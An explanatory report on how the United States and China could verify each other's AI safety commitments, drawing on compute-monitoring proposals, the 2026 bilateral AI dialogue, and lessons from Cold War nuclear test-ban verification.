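# How rival states could verify each other's AI safety commitments

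## What would states be verifying, and what have they agreed so far?

Verification is any process that one party to an international agreement uses to judge whether another is complying with it. In arms control, for example, inspectors count missiles and analysts study satellite photographs of launch sites. Researchers are now asking whether a state that promises to limit its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or to test them before use, could show a rival that it is keeping the promise. The main rivals are the United States and China, which lead in AI and compete over it. In September 2026 the two agreed to talk about AI's risks and to open a line for warning each other of incidents, but they did not agree on any method of verification.

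A state that restrains its AI development alone gives up some benefits and may fall behind its rivals. For some dangers, it also gains little safety, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND. If a carelessly built AI system could help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, it could do so wherever it was built. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 study by Harack, Trager and colleagues led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would gain by cooperating but neither can count on the other to do it. Reliable checks can make an agreement possible. Without them, the fear of falling behind also affects domestic politics. Baker and colleagues describe lawmakers in both countries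 who appear to be retreating from stricter AI rules for this reason.

### One promise, and what a rival would need to know

Two states might promise that no developer on their territory will widely deploy a large AI model until it has passed agreed tests. Baker and colleagues give a similar example, in which developers of the most advanced models would have to measure how much a new model widens access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results pointed to an unmanageable risk, the developers would have to reduce it, and show by further tests that they had, before large-scale deployment. Tests of what a model can do or how it behaves are called evaluations.

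Now one of the two states announces that its newest model has passed the tests. The announcement alone doesn't prove that the promise has held. To believe that it has, the rival would have to know that the tests ran and gave the reported results, that the tested model is the one now serving users, and that no other large model is in wide use without having been tested.

A rule sets out what a state must do, and the evidence for it is whatever lets someone else conclude that the state did it. A rule can be clear and sensible even if no such evidence exists. Harack and colleagues use "Prover" for the state that tries to demonstrate its compliance and "Verifier" for the state that examines the evidence. In a mutual agreement, each state plays both roles.

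Most proposals rely on evidence from compute, meaning both the specialised chips used to train and run AI and the amount of calculation those chips do. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that is easy to copy and hide. Harack and colleagues argue that because chips are physical objects, states can place verifiable controls on them more easily than on data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI.

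Baker and colleagues divide the Verifier's task into four subgoals. Two concern declared uses of compute, meaning those a state has reported under the agreement, and two concern undeclared uses.

For declared uses, the Verifier has to establish that the trained models and their outputs were produced as the Prover claims. In the example, this links the tested model to the one now answering the public's questions. The Verifier also has to establish that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rule requires, which here means that the test results are genuine. Either check can succeed without the other, since a sound test of one model is no evidence about a different model, and a developer can fully document the origins of a model that never passed the test.

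To check for undeclared uses, the Verifier needs a full account of what the known data centres are doing. If the declarations cover only nine tenths of a large site's working time, outsiders can't tell what happened in the remaining tenth. The Verifier also needs grounds for believing that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips that could be used for a violation. Failure here undermines all the other checks, because a state could declare its known data centres accurately and commit the violation at a hidden one.

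The same division applies to very different commitments. A ceiling on the size of training runs, a limit on military uses or a duty to share benefits would change the properties that the Verifier looks for. The rest of the work would stay much the same, because somebody must always first identify which models, data and code a state has used. Baker and colleagues also see a commercial application. The United States controls exports of high-end AI chips to whole countries, which affects harmless buyers as well as military ones. If it could check how buyers use the chips, American firms might sell more of them without weakening security.

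They confine all this to large-scale work, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. They chose this limit to cover the development and mass deployment of frontier models while excluding smaller projects.

Verifying that a developer follows a rule doesn't show that the rule keeps anyone safe. A Verifier might confirm beyond doubt that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, or that the model scores below a given mark on a test of dangerous skills. Baker and colleagues leave the question of whether such limits are safe to separate research. As algorithms improve, for example, developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of computation. A compute ceiling that prevented them from building dangerous systems when diplomats set it may therefore fail to do so a few years later, even if inspectors never find a violation.

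### Which agreements could states verify?

Harack and colleagues sorted possible AI agreements into five families. They took one or two examples from each and asked whether states could verify such an agreement if it took effect immediately, and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
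| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Transfer resources | Share specialised AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources | Combine resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
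| Regulate | Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Transfers are politically limited because a state that hands over knowledge or chips must accept the risk that the recipient will use them against it. Earlier deals on civilian nuclear energy raised the same worry. Better technology would help only slightly. Pooling is easier because states usually design joint institutions so that every member can see where the resources go. Harack and colleagues cite the European Coal and Steel Community as a case where this worked for goods central to national power.

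The widest gap between the two columns is in the row on data centres, which includes the promise to test models before release. Verification fails there today because outsiders can see almost nothing of a computation. Intelligence agencies and satellite images can reveal the broad shape of a rival's effort, such as how much it is investing in chips and electricity, but they cannot reliably reveal what the chips are calculating. The Prover therefore has to cooperate, and it needs equipment to do so. Harack and colleagues describe one scheme in which states would install narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and build a further data centre, verified by both sides, to analyse the results without exposing secrets. They think this is possible within a few years if states make a serious effort. They are much more pessimistic about weapons, because weapons move around and armies keep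 them secret.

Harack and colleagues base their verdicts on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The first is that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites need checking as well as large ones. The second is that better algorithms may rapidly raise what a given amount of compute can achieve. The third is that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. The fourth is that future treaties may have to govern even that work in detail, which rules out any method of checking that reveals secrets. A verification scheme that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions.

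That makes the "yes" for data centres more reliable than one that depended on good luck. It is still a forecast about equipment that engineers had largely yet to build, and the five-year timeline assumes serious effort. Baker and colleagues also think that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale computing. But until research has made substantial progress, they expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods, whether these sit inside the chips or beside them. The agreement between the two studies is also slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute is an author of both.

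### What the United States and China agreed

US and Chinese trade negotiators began the diplomacy. Ahead of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The American side proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents related to national security, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during their latest round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This is why both governments referred to a "next" exchange when they announced the dialogue at the end of the visit.

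*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) sets the two official texts side by side. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents. The text from China's State Council is almost identical, but it uses "AI" instead of "SI" and puts the next exchange "in" November. "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government did not use it in its own announcement. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the deal from China's state news agency, Xinhua, also uses "AI" throughout.

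The difference in names is probably harmless. A larger gap is that neither text defines "incident". Stan pointed this out within days in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), and Berkowitz added that nobody had explained what kind of notice each side would give the other. By mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

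The Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?") that people involved on the Chinese side blamed these gaps on a shortage of time in September and planned to take up specifics in November. It suggested that the two countries would have to decide what counts as a major risk, which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control, which incidents a state must report, how fast and with what information, and what happens to a state that fails to report. Setting consequences for failing to report would come closer to an enforceable obligation than anything in the September texts.

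Bessent described the American aims on 10 November, a week before Trump was due to meet Xi again in Shenzhen. He said the meeting would advance the new dialogue and that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) paired this with Trump's remark in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

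After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement builds on a 2024 understanding in which the two countries affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the new understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

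It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. In his remarks after the summit, Bessent mentioned no separate session of the dialogue. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, the commentator Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US-China AI dialogue: what should come next") that the next round was still set for November, and did not report that it had taken place. The governments may regard the leaders' own conversation as the exchange, or they may have met quietly or missed the date. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

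Abiri argued that an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, so the natural next subject is what developers must do, such as testing, before they release a powerful system. Harack and colleagues think states could learn to verify a rule of this kind. So far, though, the talks have treated testing only as a subject on which to exchange good practice, a form of knowledge sharing that needs little checking. The two leaders' most definite commitment, on military decisions, is close to the area where Harack and colleagues see the least prospect of verification, even after years of work.

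### What AI developers have asked for

Some of the pressure for verification tools has come from the companies whose work the tools would monitor. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools that would help humanity "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This means controlling the speed at which AI systems build their successors. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a stake in the subject.

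According to Amodo, a company or state might have to prove, for example, that a certain set of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones. It might also have to prove that the model running on those chips, perhaps inside a developer's own research department, is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations, or that a training run is using agreed code and data. These checks cover only declared computing, so even if they all worked, they wouldn't show whether there were other chips elsewhere. Amodo therefore expects states to keep relying on intelligence, whistleblowers and audits alongside the new tools.

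The firm also says that its list is provisional and that engineers need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most. Some tools would work for several rules, but others fit only one. The engineers are building tools for an agreement whose terms nobody has written. Amodo reports that the developers asked for tools, not for any particular limit.

Verification will depend heavily on the final wording of those terms. Suppose a pledge required developers to admit outside testers only when the developers themselves judged it suitable. A developer could turn testers away by saying the occasion was unsuitable, and no verification tool could show that it had broken the pledge.

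### Why an exchange of views is not a verified agreement

Lonergan classes the US-China dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures. Such measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, in the hope of preventing an accident or misreading from growing into a conflict. She does not count the dialogue and channel as arms control because they would not restrain either country's AI or alter the balance of power, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

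The lack of checks is less serious than it sounds because little depends on the other side's honesty. If Beijing warns Washington that a Chinese model has escaped its operators' control, Washington can act on the warning or ask for more details. It gives up nothing by listening, though a false alarm would be a nuisance. But a state that promises to hold back its own models makes a sacrifice for as long as the promise lasts, so it will want to know that its rival is making one too.

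If a year passes with no reports on the incident channel, there may have been no incidents, or there may have been several that one government did not report. The other government cannot tell which from the channel alone. Under a verified agreement, it would have its own evidence about what the declared data centres had been doing, so a year without reports would give it some reason to believe there had been no incidents.

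A state can also decline to use a voluntary channel without breaking any promise, whereas a treaty can make refusing verification a breach. Baker and colleagues concede that verification may not catch a violation as it happens, since a state that is breaking the rules can stop cooperating. But the other parties may then presume the worst, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

Talks that include no verification could still prepare for later talks about it. A Verifier cannot judge compliance with a rule that the two sides read differently, and officials could agree on the meaning of "incident" or "major risk" without admitting inspectors. The present US administration probably does not want to go much further. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward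 global governance", and he rejected "a globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. Two states could verify each other's promises without a global body, but each would have to give the other some view into its data centres, which would create a security risk.

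## Why can being checked make a state less secure, and how much certainty is enough?

An inspector who enters a military base to look for banned missiles will also see where the guards stand and how well the base works. The visit may reassure the inspector's government, but it also shows it what to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both would save money. Such agreements have recently become even rarer. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

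### Open enough to reassure, closed enough to be safe

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman model two states that bargain over a dispute in repeated rounds. One, the Prover, may arm in secret. In each round the other, the Verifier, either takes hostile action, such as war, sanctions or arming in response, or offers a settlement. The Prover chooses whether to admit monitors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to invest in weapons. The investment may fail, in which case the Verifier may notice the attempt.

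Without a deal, the Prover keeps monitors out and arms, and the Verifier either puts up with this or fights back. Both outcomes are wasteful. A deal would save the waste, and the Verifier could use part of the saving to reward the Prover for not arming. The Prover will keep its word only if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the saving, the most that the Verifier can offer and later withdraw. The chance that one round of secret arming succeeds is λ, and the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded is τ. G is how much better off the Prover would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The factor δ slightly reduces gains and losses because they arrive a round later.

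For illustration, suppose S is 10, λ is 0.1, G is 30, k is 1 and the delay is negligible. The Prover then stays honest if monitors have at least an 11% chance per round of exposing a failed attempt. If the weapons were worth 60 instead of 30, the minimum would be 44%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

The Verifier's own spies and satellites can sometimes provide enough certainty. If they cannot, the Prover has to let monitors in, and what the monitors see may improve the Verifier's chances in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness, the Verifier would do better to break the deal and exploit what it had learned. A deal with inspections therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating without giving the Verifier that incentive. If no level of openness does both, the two states cannot have a limit, even if both would gain from it.

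Surprisingly, if monitoring revealed only whether the Prover was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The Prover could then accept as much monitoring as the Verifier wanted without risk.

The model also predicts that weapons will be hardest to limit if they are small, quick to make, similar to civilian goods or kept close to other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into warheads. Production needs a few large plants that work slowly. Warhead work could take place at many military bases, where it looks much like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to see far more of what a state wants to hide.

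### What the historical cases support

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or aircraft. The naval treaties needed no inspections because a battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, where spies and newspapers could keep track of it. But a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and governments saw no way to limit air forces without inspectors. Britain's stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain opposed inspections because it was relying on other countries not to find out.

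The same conflict contributed to a war in Iraq. By 1996 the government had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing international inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

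Coe and Vaynman examine major arms races, which account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But part of their argument depends on their belief that full inspections would have satisfied the United States and prevented the Iraq war. That is hard to know, because the US government was also trying to remove the Iraqi regime.

Coe and Vaynman also give domestic politics a minor role. They argue in their appendix that without the risk to security, Washington and Moscow could have accepted as much monitoring as their most sceptical politicians wanted. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon argue instead that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, at home as well as abroad.

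The model assumes that a state that succeeds in arming reveals it at once, because it wants to bargain from strength. This fits AI poorly, since a state that had secretly trained a powerful AI might gain more by keeping quiet and using it. The Verifier would then have to rely on catching the work in progress.

### Three inspections or seven?

In the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions from far away but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so Washington wanted to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors. In August 1960 it was asking for 20 visits a year and Moscow was offering three, according to a chronology in Time. Moscow withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". It revived the offer of two or three visits in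 December 1962, and by February 1963 the United States had lowered its request to seven.

US officials explained their figure to senators on 11 March 1963, in a hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963). Adrian Fisher of the US disarmament agency said his staff had, as an exercise, sorted through the roughly 170 suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union in an average year. They discarded those that were too deep or out at sea, for example. Between 30 and 40 still looked seriously suspicious, so even seven visits would have left most of them unexamined.

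The difference between three and seven visits still mattered. Suppose the Soviet Union hid one test among 35 suspicious tremors and inspectors chose at random. They would have a 20% chance of visiting the right place with seven visits and a 9% chance with three. If there were five hidden tests among the 35, the chance of visiting at least one would be about 70% with seven visits and 38% with three. Inspectors would choose better than at random, though they might also reach the right place and find no proof. Seismologists could not say which of these chances was good enough.

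Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the senators that no system could be completely foolproof. He thought a good treaty had to deter cheating, and that any test that escaped notice had to be too small to affect the military balance. He also thought the United States had to stay ready to resume testing if the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty. Rusk attributed the cut in the American demand to seven inspections partly to a much lower estimate of the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union. He added that the number of inspections meant little until the two sides had agreed how to choose the sites, how large an area to search and for how long.

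In private talks in 1963, a Soviet negotiator complained that Washington still tied the number of visits to the number of unexplained tremors, according to a State Department record, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. Rusk thought Moscow might have expected its acceptance of inspections in principle to be enough. In April the United States and Britain reportedly offered about 30 visits over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. That figure seems to owe more to bargaining than to seismology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article by the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, concludes that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept.

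The Soviet Union would also have had more to lose from the visits than the United States. Rusk pointed out that the Soviet Union could learn much of what it needed because American society was open, while the United States had no comparable view of Soviet territory. According to a 1963 paper for the US disarmament agency, which Coe and Vaynman quote, Moscow mainly feared that inspectors would find targets for an American strike.

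The treaty that the two countries signed later that year banned only tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory, namely those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the treaty needed no on-site inspections because it left out underground tests.

### Proving that nothing happened

Radioactive debris from one site could have proved that a secret underground nuclear test had taken place, but inspectors could not have proved that there had been no test anywhere, however many sites they visited. Harack and colleagues describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof. In AI, the records of one undeclared training run would establish a violation, but clean records from every known data centre would not rule out a violation at a hidden one.

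Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors can sometimes prove a negative, and that enough of them, watching every possible site in Iraq, could have shown that the weapons programmes had ended. The Iraq Survey Group did show this when it searched the country after the invasion, but Iraq's government had fallen by then, and no state would willingly give a rival that much access. A Verifier will therefore normally have to decide how much doubt it can accept.

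The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, works to a standard of this kind. Panda describes its aim as detecting the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time. For AI, according to Daley, states would need to agree on what size of undeclared training run the system must be able to catch, how reliably and how soon it must do so, and how to count a run that several companies had divided among themselves.

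A more sensitive system will usually raise more false alarms. Coe and Vaynman leave these out of their model, in which monitors may miss an attempt to arm but never report one that did not happen. They expect a modest rate of false alarms to make little difference. But as the rate rises, deals become harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even if it complies. If each of 50 data centres had a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm in any month, the Verifier would have to deal with about six a year.

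Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences would be. If the evidence looked suspicious, a joint technical body could ask for "managed access", a visit under agreed restrictions. Baker and colleagues propose using six largely independent kinds of evidence, from security features in chips to whistleblowers, so that a Verifier could check an unclear result from one against the others.

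They also suggest that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate a procedural violation in itself. This would be safer than presuming that a state that refuses is hiding something forbidden. Iraq was hiding its leader's security arrangements, not a weapon. Other states could then respond to a refusal without claiming to know the reason for it.

They also have to respond in time. Governments between the wars had years to notice a battleship being built, but a large training run may last only months, and afterwards the developer can copy the finished model. Daley writes that a system which detects the run only after that point "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious results, and penalties that begin with measures such as extra inspections. However, the earlier an alert comes, the less evidence supports it.

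### How the problems could feed each other

Daley's main claim is that in AI these difficulties interact, so solving one may make another worse. He tests this on an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it. Developers and cloud companies would keep records that reveal any tampering, and a joint technical body would compare these records with lists of chips.

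This agreement would give warning of a rival's progress without capping it. But Daley assumes that both states already want to reduce the risk of surprise, which is plausible if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead could be decisive, the state behind might welcome warning, but the state ahead would have no reason to give it, and verification could not change that.

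Some Americans doubt that a common interest exists. A July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defence think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in important areas and gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. American leaders who believe this will see a monitoring proposal as a way to help China catch up. But states can share an interest without trusting each other. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks it is a mistake to wait for trust before cooperating (*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*).

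Even if both states want an agreement, checking compliance can give away secrets. To confirm the size of a training run, monitors might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information could reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. Fearing this, the inspected state restricts what monitors receive. The other state is then less sure that its rival is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which increases the inspected state's fear of spying.

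Better analysis can speed up the cycle. An AI system that can find a forbidden training run in a mass of records may also be able to work out a laboratory's schedule from them. Jane Vaynman made the general point in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier, because states can use the same information for military advantage.

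Daley gives a Cold War example of how opponents of a treaty can use doubt. A state could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a full test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult the method would be to carry out and what would happen to a state that tried it and failed.

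His account explains how talks could fail, but he does not show that better monitoring has ever set off the whole cycle. Coe and Vaynman describe a contrary case, in which American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 but later talks on a similar limit succeeded, after spy satellites had made the missiles easier to count. Those satellites needed no access to Soviet bases, however, whereas checks on computing would need the inspected state's cooperation.

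### Could a check reveal only the answer?

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The general idea, called structured transparency, is to let states check agreed facts while everything else stays hidden. For example, monitoring equipment might confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed limit without disclosing the model or the data.

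Coe and Vaynman's model supports this reply, because in it a state can safely accept more checking when the checks reveal less beyond compliance. There is also a precedent from the 1980s, when American negotiators devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

Coe and Vaynman also discuss an older version of the idea, in which a neutral body sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. This works only if both sides trust that body to report honestly and to keep out spies. American intelligence reportedly infiltrated such a body in Iraq. Both sides will need the same kind of trust in any equipment that does this job.

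Daley also wants checks that separate information about compliance from other secrets, which he calls "filterability". The inspected state should be able to confirm what monitors collected, kept and passed on. But he doubts that any system can stop all leaks. A long series of harmless-looking reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and records of power use. States also have to consider what a future AI system might extract from reports a rival has stored. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley does not think this shows that a whole verification system could withstand a hostile state.

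He expects filterability to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it, which seems fair on the evidence so far. Equipment that hid secrets well would remove much of the reason for refusing checks, and Coe and Vaynman's cases suggest that this reason has often been decisive. Washington and Beijing would still have to agree on how small a violation the equipment must catch and how often it may be wrong.

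## What did nuclear arms control teach about checks that an adversary will believe?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a precise limit for underground nuclear tests, then argued for more than a decade about whether one of them had broken it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, barred tests larger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect an explosion that size, so the two sides did not have to haggle over site visits as they had in 1963. The United States had recordings of the large Soviet tests, but its officials and scientists could not agree on what the recordings meant.

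### Were the Soviet tests too big?

To estimate the yield of an explosion, seismologists average the strength of the ground waves at many stations into a magnitude, then convert the magnitude into kilotons with a formula fitted to explosions of known size. The American formula came from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock below absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that carries the energy well, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American test of the same yield. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts an early warning of this problem, when the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965.

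The remedy was to subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitudes. With that correction written as b, the formula that Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give for large Nevada explosions becomes:

log₁₀ Y = 1.25(m − b) − 4.95

Y is the yield in kilotons and m is the magnitude measured from P waves, the first waves to reach a station. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2. With no correction (b = 0), that magnitude implies a yield of 630 kilotons, more than four times the limit. A correction of 0.2 lowers the estimate to about 355 kilotons, and a correction of 0.45 lowers it to about 173. The American accusation depended almost entirely on the choice of b.

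In 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests far above the limit. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. A year later the centre's scientific panel agreed that a correction was necessary but recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. This made the US less likely to miss a violation but more likely to make a false accusation. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

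Some critics of Moscow distrusted the correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that the Carter administration had adopted it instead of confronting the Soviet Union, and had thereby made tests of about 300 kilotons count as lawful. Their suspicion was understandable. If an adjustment makes a rival's apparent violations disappear, someone with no stake in the result should check it.

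Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes, seismologists at Columbia University, used surface waves to check the yields estimated from P waves. The hot rock deep under Nevada barely affects surface waves, so the yields they give need no correction for it. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* covered the larger Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 and confirmed that the P-wave bias was large. Evernden and Marsh compared the two methods on 33 Soviet explosions. Without a correction, the P-wave yields were three to four times the surface-wave yields. At Semipalatinsk, a correction of about 0.45 made them agree. A third method, using P-wave arrival times at stations listed in the Soviet Union's own bulletins, gave the same correction.

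Some of this evidence came from inside the government. Studies within the Defense Department had found the bias in the early 1970s, and Evernden worked for the US Geological Survey. The outsiders contributed by publishing calculations that other seismologists could repeat. The correct value of b did not clear Moscow completely, because the five largest Semipalatinsk tests still averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought that the tests might have been slightly over the limit, that the correction might still have been too small, or that the local rock might have affected the readings a little.

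### What an error margin permits

American officials described their seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that if a country repeatedly tested at exactly 150 kilotons, 95% of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses made a similar-sounding claim to Congress, that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton explosion has about a one in 40 chance of giving a reading of 150 or less. It is equally likely to give a reading above 600, and a country that cheats cannot control the direction of the error.

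Repeated cheating is easier to detect. If errors are purely random and a country conducts ten tests at 200 kilotons, the chance that at least one reading exceeds 300 is roughly 74%, compared with 22% for a country that conducts all ten at the limit. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they push every reading the same way, and the dispute over b was about such an error.

In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, reported in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* that about ten of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 could have estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number appeared to exceed it. All the estimates were consistent with both countries complying. Van der Vink had directed that study, so his later account with Paine, who worked for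 a group opposed to nuclear testing, does not independently confirm it. But Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had no incentive to excuse the Soviet Union, had already reached the same conclusion from its own statistics.

The administration continued to call Soviet violations likely. In June 1988 the director of the US disarmament agency told Congress that the reason was that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He was treating the lack of proof of compliance as evidence of violations.

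The treaty offered a partial solution. Once both countries had ratified it, each had to give the other the yields of two past tests at each distinct site, which would have helped settle the value of b. But senators hesitated to ratify the treaty because they doubted the measurements, and without ratification neither country had to share the data that would have improved them. The two governments exchanged the figures in June 1988, twelve years late. Either state could have misreported its yields, so many experts still wanted an independent measurement to check them.

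### Private scientists at the edge of a secret test site

While the governments argued, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that opposed nuclear testing, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The NRDC wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. Under the agreement of 28 May 1986, each country would have three seismic stations around its main test site, with scientists from the other country taking part. American university researchers set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. On the same day, the Soviet leadership decided to tell Washington that it supported the project (*On building seismic stations*, 1986).

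The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the cost of the first year at $2.4 million. The group planned to lower instruments into boreholes 300 feet deep, where they could detect explosions as small as a few tons on the test site. The American half of the exchange moved more slowly. The US government would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada only if they also agreed to watch a nuclear test and a demonstration of Washington's preferred measuring method. The Soviet side said the seismologists were the wrong delegation for that, and they made their first visit without going to the sites.

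The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests when the stations opened, and it did not resume them until February 1987. That September, the American and Soviet scientists set off three chemical explosions of known size near the site, partly to test the stations' sensitivity. One explosion of only ten tons showed up clearly at a station 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving at about the same time. In April 1988 the partners planned similar blasts in Nevada, of up to 15 tons of TNT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*. The recordings did not settle how small a secret test a national network could detect. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that experts disagreed about how far results from around one test site applied to the rest of the Soviet Union.

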